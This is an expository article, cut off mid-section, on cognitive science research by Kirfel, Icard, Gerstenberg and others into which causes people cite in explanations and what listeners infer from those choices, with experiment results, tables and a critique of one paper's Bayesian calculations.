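# Tobias Gerstenberg and Lara Kirfel on what causal explanations communicate

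## Which causes people cite when they explain an event

A causal explanation answers a why-question by naming something that helped bring about an event. Nearly every event has many causes, but in ordinary conversation people explain it by naming only one or a few. When asked why a forest burned, people cite the lightning, although the fire also needed oxygen and dry leaves. Psychologists and philosophers call this *causal selection*. John Stuart Mill puzzled over it in 1843.

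When people explain a forest fire, they cite the lightning and leave out the oxygen, even though the oxygen also influenced the fire. This isn't because they don't know about the other causes. Quillien and Lucas (2023) point out in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* that someone could know everything about how the fire came about and still have no view on whether the lightning was "more of a cause" than the oxygen. The colour of the trees differs from the oxygen because it had no influence on the fire at all.

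Lara Kirfel, Thomas Icard and Tobias Gerstenberg have studied what this habit lets people communicate. Icard is a philosopher and Gerstenberg a psychologist, both at Stanford University. Kirfel, a cognitive scientist, was finishing her doctorate at University College London when the three presented their first joint paper, *Learning from explanations*, at a cognitive science conference in 2020. They expanded it into a journal article, *Inference From Explanation*. All three had already worked on causal selection. Icard had helped devise a mathematical theory of it, which Kirfel and her London colleague David Lagnado then tested against a rival theory in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*.

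### Normality and causal structure

Which causes people cite depends largely on *normality*, meaning how well an event fits what usually happens or what ought to happen. An event is abnormal if it violates either a statistical norm or a prescriptive one. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) give an example of each in *Normality and actual causal strength*. Winters in Oregon are mostly overcast, so a sunny one would violate a statistical norm. Police officers who deny a defendant's rights violate a prescriptive norm, even if most officers do the same.

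Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser introduced a story in 2008 that shows how prescriptive norms affect which cause people cite. A university receptionist keeps pens on her desk. The department lets administrative assistants take them and tells professors to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has an urgent message to write down but no pen. Most people say that the professor caused the problem. In a second version the department lets everyone take pens, and people are much less willing to blame the shortage on the professor, even though professors take pens just as often as before. Other researchers set the two kinds of norm against each other in a version where assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were not allowed to but always did. People still tended to pick the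 professor as the cause.

Which cause people cite also depends on how the causes combine. In a *conjunctive structure* the outcome needs both causes, as a fire needs both a spark and oxygen. In a *disjunctive structure* either cause alone is enough. For example, if two people walk into a room together and set off a motion detector, either of them would have set it off alone.

### A preference that reverses

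For decades, theorists assumed that people simply prefer to cite abnormal causes. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré took this view in 1959, and psychologists later found considerable support for it. But the early experiments mostly used conjunctive cases, in which the outcome requires both causes, as when a receptionist runs out of pens only because two people each took one.

Icard and colleagues compared the two structures directly. In one of their stories Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same moment and a motion detector goes off. Suzy always has permission to be there; Billy has it in some versions and not in others. The detector responds either to one person or only to two. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that Billy caused the detector to go off, from 1 to 7. Three further stories followed the same plan, and a second experiment replaced broken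 rules with improbable events. The average ratings were these:

| Norm and structure | Cause fits the norm | Cause violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive, conjunctive | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Prescriptive, disjunctive | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Statistical, conjunctive | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Statistical, disjunctive | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Violating a norm made Billy more of a cause when the outcome needed both causes, and less of one when either was enough. The decrease was smaller than the increase, and in the experiment on improbable events, 110 of the 480 participants were excluded for failing a comprehension check. Still, the reversal appeared with both kinds of norm, and its size did not differ reliably between stories.

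All of this evidence came from written stories about people, many of whom were doing something wrong. Perhaps participants were making a social point about Billy rather than judging causes. To test this, Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, showed participants animations of colliding balls instead.

Two balls, A and B, roll toward a third ball, E, which lies still in front of a gate. A and B must each get past a block. One block lets a ball through 80% of the time and the other only 20% of the time. In half of the design, the structure is conjunctive, so E goes through the gate only if both A and B get past their blocks. In the other half, one ball is enough. Participants learned the odds by watching ten clips. They then saw a clip in which both balls got past their blocks and E went through the gate, and they chose whether "because ball A got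 past its block" or "because ball B got past its block" better explained why E went through.

In the conjunctive version, participants chose the ball that had been unlikely to get through, and in the disjunctive version they chose the one that had been likely to. Nobody in the animation breaks a rule, and ball E's passing the gate has no good or bad consequences. Kirfel and colleagues stress that the disjunctive result is the surprising one. In the final clip, the improbable ball is equally odd in both versions, but whether people cite it depends on what the gate requires. The older idea that people cite odd events because they stand out does not explain this difference.

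### Weighing what might have happened

One family of theories traces the pattern to *counterfactuals*, thoughts about how things could have gone otherwise. An abnormal event tends to bring its normal alternative to mind. A driver who has an accident on an unfamiliar road home will think about the usual road, while a driver who has one on the usual road is less likely to think about the unfamiliar one. What people conclude from these thoughts depends on whether the cause was necessary, meaning that the outcome would not have occurred without it, and whether it was sufficient, meaning that it would have produced the outcome even if other circumstances had been a little different.

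Icard and colleagues turned this into a formula. Imagine someone replaying the event many times in thought. In some replays the cause C is absent, and the person checks necessity: with everything else as it really was, does the outcome now fail? In the others C is present, and the person checks sufficiency: with the other cause free to vary, does the outcome still follow? The strength of C as a cause is the share of replays that pass their check:

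strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

The animations illustrate the formula. In the conjunctive version, each ball was fully necessary, so its necessity is 1. Its sufficiency is the probability that the other ball also gets through. The unlikely ball therefore scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the likely ball scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. In the disjunctive version, each ball was fully sufficient, so neither was necessary. The formula reduces to the ball's own probability, which is 0.2 for the unlikely ball and 0.8 for the likely one. The unlikely ball thus scores higher in the conjunctive version and the likely ball scores higher in the disjunctive version, which matches the participants' preferences.

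Icard and colleagues let P stand for how readily a possibility comes to mind, so that it covers broken rules as well as unlikely events. This reading of P has some support, since people asked to imagine alternatives to an event tend to produce common ones and morally better ones.

The formula was designed to fit effects known from earlier experiments, some of them run by two of its designers, Kominsky and Knobe. In one, Alex wins a game only by flipping heads and also rolling high enough with two dice. People give the coin less credit for the win when the dice roll was a long shot than when it was nearly certain. If Alex needs only one of the two, the odds on the dice make no difference to the coin's credit. Matching those results was a minimum requirement. The reversal in disjunctive cases was a new prediction, which no older measure of causal strength had made, and it was confirmed. *An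 interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022), a later and much larger study, tested the further prediction that the effect of one factor's norm violation depends on whether the other factor violates a norm too.

None of this proves that people run through replays in their heads, and Icard and colleagues say they did not test this. The general idea that causal judgments depend on counterfactuals is also better supported than any one formula, since different formulas can start from it. Quillien and Lucas, for example, propose that people imagine possibilities that are likely in themselves and close to what really happened, then judge how strongly cause and outcome go together across them. They report that their formula fit people's judgments better than the alternatives they tested in four new experiments.

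### Causes and blame

Other researchers think that when people talk about causes, they are really, or partly, talking about responsibility. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, illustrate the effect that both camps want to explain. Mark is rollerblading on a footpath behind Lauren. A cat jumps out, Lauren steps sideways in fright, and the two collide. People overwhelmingly name the cat as the cause, but when the story includes a rule against rollerblading on the footpath, they overwhelmingly name Mark.

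The psychologist Mark Alicke attributes this to bias. He thinks people want to blame the rule-breaker and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann attribute it to language. They think people hear "Who caused it?" as "Who should answer for it?" The philosopher Justin Sytsma goes further and holds that the everyday concept of a cause is partly normative, so people who name the rule-breaker are using the word "cause" correctly.

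Kirfel and colleagues raise three difficulties for the view that naming a cause means assigning blame. The plainest is that some explanations are about balls, and it is hard to hear "ball E went through the gate because ball A got past the block" as an accusation. Normality also affects causal judgments when the outcome is good or neutral, so there is nothing to blame anyone for. Finally, in disjunctive cases people cite the person who followed the rule, who would be the wrong person to blame.

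Sytsma (2021) answers the point about inanimate things in *Crossed Wires*, which reports six studies with 1,492 participants on a story about a machine in which an artifact violates a norm. People tended to call the artifact responsible and even to blame it, in a broadly normative but not moral sense. This weakens the assumption that blame applies only to people. The finding applies less well to the animations, because a ball that beats 20% odds has not malfunctioned or departed from anything it was meant to do.

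Researchers also disagree about the facts. Icard and colleagues found the same pattern for unusual events as for broken rules. But Sytsma (2020), in *Causation, Responsibility, and Typicality*, argues that the responsibility view predicts a very different pattern when a person merely does something unusual, and reports that the evidence supports this prediction. Sytsma (2021), in *The Responsibility Account*, observes that the competing explanations also disagree about how wide the phenomenon is, including which kinds of norm produce it.

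The newest evidence for bias comes from experiments on silly rules. Güver and Kneer give the example of a rule that lets people rollerblade on the footpath unless they are wearing a grey shirt. The shirt's color doesn't affect whether anyone gets hurt, yet in five experiments with 2,688 participants, people rated those who broke silly or irrelevant rules as more of a cause. Güver and Kneer count this against both the responsibility view and the counterfactual view, since Mark, the skater in the grey shirt, would also have hit Lauren if his shirt had been blue. A counterfactual theorist could perhaps reply that Mark might also have obeyed the rule by not skating, which would have prevented the collision. But the finding is still awkward, and it suggests that some of what people say about rule-breakers comes from a wish to blame them. Icard and colleagues similarly found that a rule violation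 raised causal ratings least in the one conjunctive story with a good outcome, possibly because participants did not want to give a wrongdoer credit.

So blame probably has some influence on judgments about people who break rules, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Güver and Kneer's argument doesn't cover statistical norms, and nobody has yet convincingly explained why people would blame the rule-keeper when either cause alone was enough to produce the outcome. Kirfel and colleagues mention proposals that appeal to what the agent could have foreseen, but they regard the blame theories as too imprecise to predict the results in these disjunctive cases. A third account holds that people cite the causes on which it would be most useful to intervene.

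### Explaining something to someone

In their joint experiments, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg asked what a listener could infer from this regularity, rather than trying to decide between these accounts. This is a question in *pragmatics*, the study of how listeners get from what someone says to what that person means. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation works because people expect one another to cooperate, and so to say things that suit the purpose at hand. A listener who assumes this can learn a lot from a few words by asking what would have made them sensible to say.

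The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that the verb "to explain" takes three terms: "Someone explains something to someone." Most philosophical theories had instead treated explanation as a relation between facts, without a speaker or listener. Kirfel and colleagues adopt Hilton's view. Suppose a friend who saw the animation says that ball E went through the gate because ball A got past its block. The listener knows that both balls had to get through, but not the odds. If the friend knows what happened and chooses causes the way people generally do, ball A was probably the less likely of the two to get through. Kirfel and her colleagues ran experiments to test whether listeners infer this from the explanation.

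## What listeners infer from the cause a speaker chose

Kirfel and colleagues introduce the idea with a story about Suzy, who must pass tests in both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly, but her flatmate can't remember which is which. When the results come, Suzy says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" It sounds as if anatomy was her weak subject, though she hasn't said so.

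The flatmate can work this out by imagining each possibility. If anatomy was Suzy's weak subject, she would probably mention anatomy, because she needed both passes and people tend to cite the unlikely cause in a conjunctive structure. If physiology was her weak subject, she would probably mention physiology instead. She mentioned anatomy, so that was probably her weak subject. Kirfel and colleagues propose that listeners make this inference by asking what they themselves would have said in each situation.

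Suzy's flatmate can only make this inference if Suzy is well informed and cooperative, uses "because" in the ordinary way and picks causes much as her flatmate would. Suzy doesn't have to think about what her flatmate will conclude. Her cheering might also be a clue, so the experiments used plain statements that didn't show the speaker's feelings.

The flatmate could use the same reasoning to infer the admission rules, even though Suzy doesn't mention them. Suppose the flatmate remembers that anatomy was Suzy's weak subject but doesn't know whether the school requires both passes or only one. Her remark crediting anatomy suggests that it requires both, since people cite the unlikely cause mainly when both are needed. If she had credited physiology, the test she was likely to pass, that would have suggested that one pass was enough. But if Suzy were known for citing the unlikely event whatever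 the rules, the flatmate could learn nothing about them from her remark.

### Inferring how unusual the cause was

In their first experiment, Kirfel and colleagues told participants the causal structure and tested whether they could infer how normal the cited cause was. The researchers recruited 210 people online and kept 154. Sixty-seven saw the colliding balls from Gerstenberg and Icard's study. The other 87 saw an animated version of the motion-detector story, in which Billy and a different Suzy share an office. Their boss tells one of them to come in at nine the next morning and the other to stay away. Both come in, and the detector goes off.

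Participants first acted as speakers, watching a clip and choosing between two explanations, each citing a different cause, as in the earlier study with the balls. They chose the abnormal cause 89% of the time in conjunctive cases and 32% of the time in disjunctive ones, replicating the reversal found in earlier work.

Participants then took the role of listener. They saw a diagram of a similar scene that showed the structure but left out the odds for each ball or, in the office scenes, the boss's instructions. They learned that Ben, a fictional participant, had watched the whole scene and chosen an explanation such as "because ball A went through the blocker". They moved a slider between two pictures of what Ben might have seen, one in which his chosen cause was abnormal and one in which it was normal. On a scale where 100 means certainty that the cause was abnormal and 50 means no idea,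 the average answer was 84.6 for conjunctive structures and 41.4 for disjunctive ones. The results were much the same for the balls and the office workers.

The inference is strong in the conjunctive case but weak in the disjunctive one, where 41.4 is not far below the midpoint and individual answers varied widely. In the disjunctive version with the balls, 27% of participants had cited the unlikely ball themselves, yet 43% leaned toward thinking that Ben had cited it. Listeners learn less from the cause a speaker cites when either cause would have been enough, partly because speakers are less consistent in such cases.

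Participants who had cited the abnormal cause themselves were also more likely to think that Ben had done so. This is what one would expect if listeners ask what they would have said. However, participants had made their own choice only a moment earlier, in nearly the same scene, which may have prompted them to use it as a guide. The experiment doesn't show how often people do this unprompted.

### Inferring whether the outcome needed both causes

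The second experiment tested the inference from normality to structure. Kirfel and colleagues recruited 213 people and kept 143. This time participants learned about both structures and chose an explanation for each. The office story now had two offices, one for each kind of detector. For the listener's task, the researchers hid the part of the picture that would have revealed the structure, either by greying out ball E's starting position or by leaving the office floor blank. Participants knew which cause was abnormal, learned which one Ben had cited, and judged which structure he had seen.

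On a scale where 100 means certainty that the structure was conjunctive, participants' ratings averaged 74.1 when Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27.3 when he cited the normal one. So they drew the inference about equally strongly in both directions.

Participants' inferences also varied with which causes they themselves cited. Eighty of the 143 showed the usual reversal between the two structures, and their average answers after the two kinds of explanation differed by 59 points. The difference was about 31 points among the 44 who cited the abnormal cause both times, and also among the 16 who cited the normal cause both times.

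It is odd that these groups showed any difference, because someone who would cite the abnormal cause in either structure should learn nothing about the structure when Ben cites it. Kirfel and colleagues answer that a person might favor the abnormal cause in both structures but favor it more strongly in the conjunctive one, which a single choice would not show. Alternatively, these participants may have known that other people choose differently.

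### What Bayes' rule predicts

Kirfel and colleagues use Bayes' rule to predict how strong the inferences should be. The rule weighs each possible situation by how likely it was beforehand and by how likely a speaker in that situation would be to say what this speaker said. In the second experiment, participants cited the abnormal cause 87% of the time in conjunctive cases and 33% of the time in disjunctive ones. If the two structures were equally likely to begin with, then after Ben cites the abnormal cause:

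P(conjunctive) = (0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725

This is very close to the observed 74.1. For the case where Ben cites the normal cause, the paper gives 0.275, which is also close to what participants answered. But that figure is wrong. People cited the normal cause 13% of the time in conjunctive cases and 67% of the time in disjunctive ones, so the calculation should be:

P(conjunctive) = (0.13 × 0.5) / (0.13 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.5) ≈ 0.16

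The figure 0.275 is a different quantity. It is the probability of a *disjunctive* structure after Ben cites the *abnormal* cause, calculated as 1 minus 0.725.

The error matters because Kirfel and colleagues wrongly argue that Bayes' rule explains why the answers lay about equally far above and below the midpoint. With equal priors, the rule predicts this symmetry only if speakers prefer abnormal causes in conjunctive cases as strongly as they prefer normal causes in disjunctive ones, and these preferences are not equally strong. People seldom cite a normal cause when the outcome needed both causes, so hearing one cited should be especially good evidence that one cause was enough, but participants did not treat it that way.

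The rule can also be applied to the first experiment. With two causes and equal priors, its prediction there is just the rate at which speakers cited the abnormal cause. The corrected predictions and the average answers compare as follows:

| What the listener learned | What the listener judged | Bayes' rule | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The structure was conjunctive | Chance that the cited cause was abnormal | 89 | 84.6 |
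| The structure was disjunctive | Chance that the cited cause was abnormal | 32 | 41.4 |
| The speaker cited the abnormal cause | Chance that the structure was conjunctive | 72.5 | 74.1 |
| The speaker cited the normal cause | Chance that the structure was conjunctive | 16 | 27.3 |

In three of the four cases, participants were more cautious than the rule. That could be because people avoid the ends of a slider, or because they underestimate how consistent other speakers are.

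The same slip affects the paper's account of the individual differences. Kirfel and colleagues suppose that people who switch causes cite the abnormal one 80% of the time in conjunctive cases and 30% in disjunctive ones, while people who always cite the abnormal cause have rates of 95% and 60%. They calculate that the switchers' answers should differ by 0.46 between the two kinds of explanation, and the others' by only 0.22. The correct differences are 0.73 − 0.22 = 0.51 for the switchers and 0.61 − 0.11 = 0.50 for the others. With these rates, the two groups should therefore differ very little, but the actual differences were 59 points for the switchers and 31 for the others. Other rates would fit better. If the rates for people who always cite the abnormal cause were 85% and 70%, for instance, their predicted difference would fall to about 0.22. The explanation may still be right, but each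 participant chose only once per structure, which is far too little to estimate anyone's rates.

Neither the laboratory's web page for the article by Kirfel and colleagues nor its list of *Publications* mentions a correction. The main findings come from participants' answers, which don't depend on the calculation. The direction of the prediction also stays the same. As long as speakers cite abnormal causes more often in conjunctive cases than in disjunctive ones, Bayes' rule favors a conjunctive structure when a speaker cites an abnormal cause and a disjunctive structure when the speaker cites a normal one.

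The design gives better reasons for caution. Participants always chose between two possibilities drawn by the researchers. Ben was fictional and also had to choose between two sentences, whereas a real speaker could have mentioned both causes. The researchers also excluded 27% of participants in the first experiment and 33% in the second, mostly because they had misunderstood the setup or failed a check on it. That makes sense for testing whether people *can* draw these inferences, but many listeners in ordinary conversation will understand the situation just as poorly. A listener who knows neither the causal structure nor how normal the causes are can infer only that the structure and normality fit together in one of the usual ways.

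### Learning a whole system from explanations

Two later studies gave listeners many more possibilities. In *Show and tell*, Nam, Hughes and colleagues (2023) asked 156 people to work out how devices with three lights were wired. Any light might switch on any other, which allowed 25 different wirings. Some participants saw which lights came on, some read explanations such as "B activated because A activated", and some got both. After ten rounds, people who had only watched the lights identified about 44% of the connections correctly, no better than when they started. People who had only read explanations reached about 71%, and those who got both did no better. For 48 of the 53 people who got both, a model that ignored the lights fit their answers better than one that used them.

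These explanations came from a robot that always told the truth but did not try to be as informative as possible, so its choice of cause gave no information about normality. Participants benefited mostly from the literal meaning of "because", including the direction of the connection, which the lights alone did not show. They sometimes inferred more than the robot had said. When told that B came on but *not* because of C, they tended to infer that A switches on B, while the ideal reasoner in the study leaned toward a connection from B to A.

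In *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of cause helps people infer a rule. Their 298 participants drew a ball from each of four urns, A to D, whose chances of yielding a colored ball were 90%, 60%, 40% and 10%. Participants won if they drew a colored ball from urn C or from both A and D, but they weren't told this rule. Everyone saw the same ten draws and then predicted the result of all 16 possible combinations.

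One group saw only the draws and their results, and averaged 11.93 correct predictions. A second group also read explanations citing the cause that the formulas of Icard and colleagues and of Quillien and Lucas both predict people would select. They averaged 12.76. A third group read explanations that were equally true but cited other contributing causes. They averaged 11.01, fewer than the group that read no explanations. A true explanation can evidently mislead if it cites a cause that people wouldn't normally pick.

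The benefit was modest, though, and participants may have gotten it by noticing which urn was mentioned most often, rather than by reasoning about how speakers choose causes. The well-chosen explanations mentioned urn C every time, and in three of the four distinct cases they mentioned only C. Many participants concluded that C alone decided the game, a rule that is correct for 14 of the 16 combinations.

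### Verbs and blame

Speakers also choose how to describe a cause. *Causation, Meaning, and Communication* (Beller and Gerstenberg, 2025) studies what people infer from "caused", "enabled" and "affected". In this account, anything that causes an outcome also enables it, and anything that enables it also affects it. Suppose ball B goes through a gate. Ball A "affected" this outcome if A made any difference to whether or how it happened, or would have been enough to bring it about. A "enabled" the outcome if A was necessary or sufficient for it. A "caused" the outcome if A also changed how it happened, typically by hitting B. A listener who hears the weaker word "enabled" can therefore infer that "caused" would have been wrong.

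People find it odd to say that dry weather caused a wildfire but didn't enable it. The 53 people who judged sentences of this form rated their acceptability at only 2.98 out of 7 on average. Sentences in the opposite order ("enabled it but didn't cause it") averaged 4.75. The low rating conflicts with earlier theories that causing and enabling exclude each other, which imply that "caused it but didn't enable it" should be fine to say.

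Beller and Gerstenberg used a Rational Speech Act model to predict what listeners would infer. In this mathematical model, speakers choose words by their expected effect on a listener, and listeners reason about that choice. Participants saw two clips and the sentence that someone had picked to describe one of them, then judged which clip that person had seen. In one pair, ball A either hit ball B through the gate or knocked a box out of B's way. When told that A "enabled" B to go through, participants strongly favored the clip with the box, although by the definitions the word is true of both clips. Across all 36 trials, the model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the average answers of the 50 participants, out of 71, whose data were kept. The correlation was 0.82 for a version of the model in which the listener took words literally.

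An even simpler method predicted the listeners' answers better, with a correlation of 0.95. For each clip, it used the share of people in an earlier experiment who had described the clip with the word in question. This result supports the idea that people interpret a speaker by considering what they would have said themselves, and it suggests that the model's remaining errors lie in its account of speakers. For example, the model predicted that listeners would connect "affected" with a ball that nudged B along when B was already heading for the gate, but they connected it with a ball that hit B at the same moment as another ball did.

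Blame can be informative for the same reason. If a soccer fan blames the goalkeeper for a defeat, a friend who missed the match may infer that the goalkeeper let in an easy shot. Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference from social evaluation*, gave 50 people 15 short stories in which someone blames one person more than another. The stories covered effort, ability, knowledge, intention and how close the people were to each other. In one, Andrew blames George more than Amanda for a failed group project, and participants had to say who didn't try very hard. The predicted answer was George. Participants gave the predicted answer in an average of 13.16 of the 15 stories, where guessing would give 7.5.

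Two further experiments used graded judgments. In one, an office worker fetches coffee for a colleague, and participants infer the route from how much praise the worker received. The researchers assumed that praise depends on extra effort, so a long walk earns little praise if the coffee shop was on the way. Davis and colleagues report that models of how people assign praise and blame, inverted with Bayes' rule, accurately predicted participants' inferences.

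### The same message with the opposite habits

All of these inferences depend on speakers and listeners sharing a habit of causal selection. Kirfel and colleagues point out that although this habit makes explanations informative, that may not be why people have it. The opposite habit would be just as informative. If everyone cited the normal cause when the outcome needed both causes, and the abnormal cause when either was enough, Suzy would mention the test she had expected to pass. Her flatmate, knowing the custom, would correctly infer that the other test was the hard one. With the percentages reversed, Bayes' rule gives the same results with "normal" and "abnormal" swapped.

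The need to be understood can explain why people share a pattern of causal selection. But the opposite pattern would serve that need equally well, just as everyone gains from driving on the same side of the road, whether left or right. Unless the shared pattern is an accident, something else must explain why speakers have it rather than its opposite.

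## Why speakers choose the causes they do

One possible explanation is that speakers cite the cause that would be most useful for the listener to act on. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a car that often fails to start. A friend finds worn spark plugs and a damaged timing belt. Either fault can stop the engine, but the plugs do so often and the belt rarely. Each repair costs about $300. The owner plans to sell the car soon and wants to spend as little as possible. When the mechanic asks why the engine failed, naming both faults would be more complete, but naming only the spark plugs gets the more useful repair done.

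Philosophers had already linked explanation to *intervention*, setting a cause or changing its probability from outside while leaving the rest of the situation alone. Kirfel and colleagues used the colliding balls to show how this link could account for the usual pattern of causal selection. They suppose that the optimal intervention is the one that most changes the probability of the outcome. Ball A has a 20% chance of getting past its block, and ball B has an 80% chance. To find how much difference intervening on either ball makes, one compares ball E's chance of going through the gate when someone makes sure that ball gets past its block with E's chance when someone stops it.

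| Structure | Ball | E's chance if the ball gets past | E's chance if it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | A (unlikely) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Conjunctive | B (likely) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Disjunctive | A (unlikely) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Disjunctive | B (likely) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Ball B will probably do its part, so ball A makes a large difference when E needs both balls and little difference when one is enough. So people usually cite the ball that makes more difference. If they had the opposite habit, listeners could adapt by acting on whichever cause the speaker left out, but that would work only if there were just two causes.

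"Optimal" can also mean making the outcome as likely as possible. Ball A is then still the better choice in the conjunctive case, but the balls tie in the disjunctive case because either one guarantees the outcome. This might help explain why speakers are less consistent in disjunctive cases. Kirfel and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that an abnormal event is often worth mentioning simply because the listener wouldn't have assumed it. In conjunctive cases, the abnormal event is also the better one to act on, but in disjunctive cases the speaker has to choose between the more surprising cause and the more useful one.

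Kirfel and colleagues ask why a speaker would need to point out which cause to act on. Their experiments showed that listeners can work out missing facts from an explanation, and a listener who knows all the facts can calculate what to do. They give two answers. First, real listeners often know much less than the participants did, but even someone who knows neither the structure nor the odds can act on "because ball A got past its block", since ball A is the one to act on whether it was unlikely and necessary or likely and sufficient. Second, the calculation can be hard, and a speaker who has already done it can save the listener the work.

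### An experiment with two switches

Kirfel, Harding and colleagues tested the idea by changing which intervention was best. Their 590 participants played a game show with a teammate. A blue switch came on 80% of the time and an orange switch 20% of the time. Some participants played to win points and others to avoid losing them. Everyone played a conjunctive version, in which the team won or lost a point only if both switches came on, and a disjunctive version, in which one switch was enough.

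Participants first said which switch they would act on themselves. They then saw a round in which both switches came on. The teammate, who was about to act on one switch in the next round, knew the structure but not which switch was more likely to come on. She asked why the team had scored (or lost) a point. Participants could answer that it was because the blue switch turned on, that it was because the orange switch did, or that both explanations were equally good.

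The researchers also varied what the players could do to a switch. A "hard" intervention turned it on for certain, a "soft" one raised its chance of coming on by 20 percentage points, and a "fixed" one set that chance to 90%. For players trying to avoid losses, the interventions turned the switch off, lowered its chance by 20 points, or set it to 10%. Combining the three interventions with two structures and two kinds of outcome gave twelve conditions. The table lists the chance of a good result after acting on the orange (abnormal) switch, followed by the chance after acting on the blue (normal) one.

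| Structure and goal | Hard | Soft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive, win points | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.18 |
| Conjunctive, avoid losses | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Disjunctive, win points | 1 / 1 | 0.88 / 1 | 0.98 / 0.92 |
| Disjunctive, avoid losses | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.72 |

In eight of the twelve conditions, the better switch is the one people would usually cite anyway, and in two the switches tie. The other two, both fixed conditions, provide the sharpest test because the usual pattern reverses. In the disjunctive game played to win, for example, raising the orange switch from 20% to 90% helps more than raising the blue one from 80% to 90%. The team misses the point only if both switches stay off, which has a 2% chance after a boost to orange and an 8% chance after a boost to blue. Speakers will therefore say "orange" if they want to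 point to the better switch, but "blue" if they cite normal causes in disjunctive structures out of habit.

If the teammate treats "because the blue switch turned on" as a clue to the odds, as listeners did in the earlier experiments, she will infer that the blue switch is more likely to turn on, so she will boost orange. The researchers assumed that speakers instead expect her to take the answer as pointing to the switch she should boost, in which case she will boost blue.

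### Weighing accuracy against relevance

To predict the answers, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues adapted a model of communication by Theodore Sumers and colleagues. Speakers in the model care about *relevance*, meaning how well the listener will do after hearing the answer, and about *accuracy*. The probability of each answer is proportional to

exp(β × (λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × accuracy))

The weight λ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about accuracy, to 1, for one who cares only about relevance. The higher β is, the more reliably speakers give the answer with the highest score. The best-fitting values were λ = 0.84 and β = 3.51.

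Take the conjunctive game played to win, with a hard intervention. The relevance of citing a switch is the team's chance of scoring if the teammate acts on it, which is 0.8 for orange and 0.2 for blue. "Both are equally good" gets the average, 0.5. It also gets an accuracy of 1, while citing either switch gets 0. The scores are therefore:

- orange: 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.672
- blue: 0.84 × 0.2 = 0.168
- no preference: 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.58

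Multiplying each score by 3.51 and applying the exponential gives about 10.6, 1.8 and 7.7. Dividing each number by their sum gives the model's prediction that 53% of speakers cite orange, 9% cite blue and 38% express no preference.

The researchers define accuracy oddly. Saying that the team scored because the orange switch turned on is true, but it gets no credit for accuracy. They reason that both switches were causes, so a speaker who wanted only to be accurate wouldn't single one out. But "accuracy" then covers whatever leads people to choose "both are equally good", which could include indifference or not knowing what to say.

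When participants chose a switch for themselves, their choices closely followed the expected rewards, with a correlation of 0.87 between prediction and data. Their explanations showed the same tendency, but "no preference" was more popular in every condition. The full model's predictions correlated with the explanations at 0.81, compared with 0.61 for a model with only relevance and 0.47 for one with only accuracy. Neither simpler model could have done very well, because the accuracy model makes the same prediction in all twelve conditions and the relevance model can never predict "no preference" as the most popular answer when one switch is better.

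The full model also mispredicted explanations in the disjunctive game played to avoid losses, with a fixed intervention. In that game, acting on the blue switch gives a 72% chance of success and acting on the orange one only 18%. With the fitted values, the formula predicts that 50% of participants will cite blue and 40% will express no preference. Participants did choose blue when acting for themselves, but when explaining they most often expressed no preference.

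The reversal conditions are a weak test of the fitted model because the rewards for the two switches are so close. With rewards of 0.98 and 0.92, the formula gives 29% for the better switch, 24% for the worse one and 47% for no preference. If the switches were tied, it would give 27%, 27% and 47%. Kirfel, Harding and colleagues conclude that people cite the causes that are best to act on, but they don't discuss the explanations in the two reversal conditions separately. A reversal with a larger difference between the rewards would be more convincing.

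The experiment also drew attention to acting, because participants had just chosen a switch themselves and the teammate was about to do the same. The results are good evidence that people can fit an explanation to what a listener is about to do, but weaker evidence that they do so in ordinary conversation. The researchers note that a speaker in ordinary conversation often doesn't know what the listener wants or can do.

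### A theory of explanation that starts with the listener

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) offer a theory that also covers speakers who don't know the listener's plans. The theory is a Rational Speech Act model with three characters, each of whom reasons about the one before. The paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in 2026.

The *literal listener* discards every possibility in which a statement is false. "E because C" is true only if C was an *actual cause* of E, meaning that C contributed to E on this occasion. Suppose a friend comes home from a work trip with a tan. She could have got it from a tanning salon, or from being in Rome if it was sunny there. Five combinations of Rome, sun and salon would explain the tan. "Because I was in Rome" is true in only two of them, and it was sunny in both, so the listener also learns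 that it was sunny there.

The *speaker* knows what happened and chooses the statement that will help this listener most. Suppose a house with a thatched roof catches fire during a drought, and a neighbor with a thatched roof asks why. The neighbor considers four possible causes equally likely: the thatch alone, the drought alone, both together, or either one being enough. In fact the fire needed both. "Because the roof was thatched" rules out the drought alone, and "because there was a drought" rules out the thatch alone, so the two answers are equally informative. But the answer about thatch is more useful to the neighbor, who is deciding whether to replace a roof.

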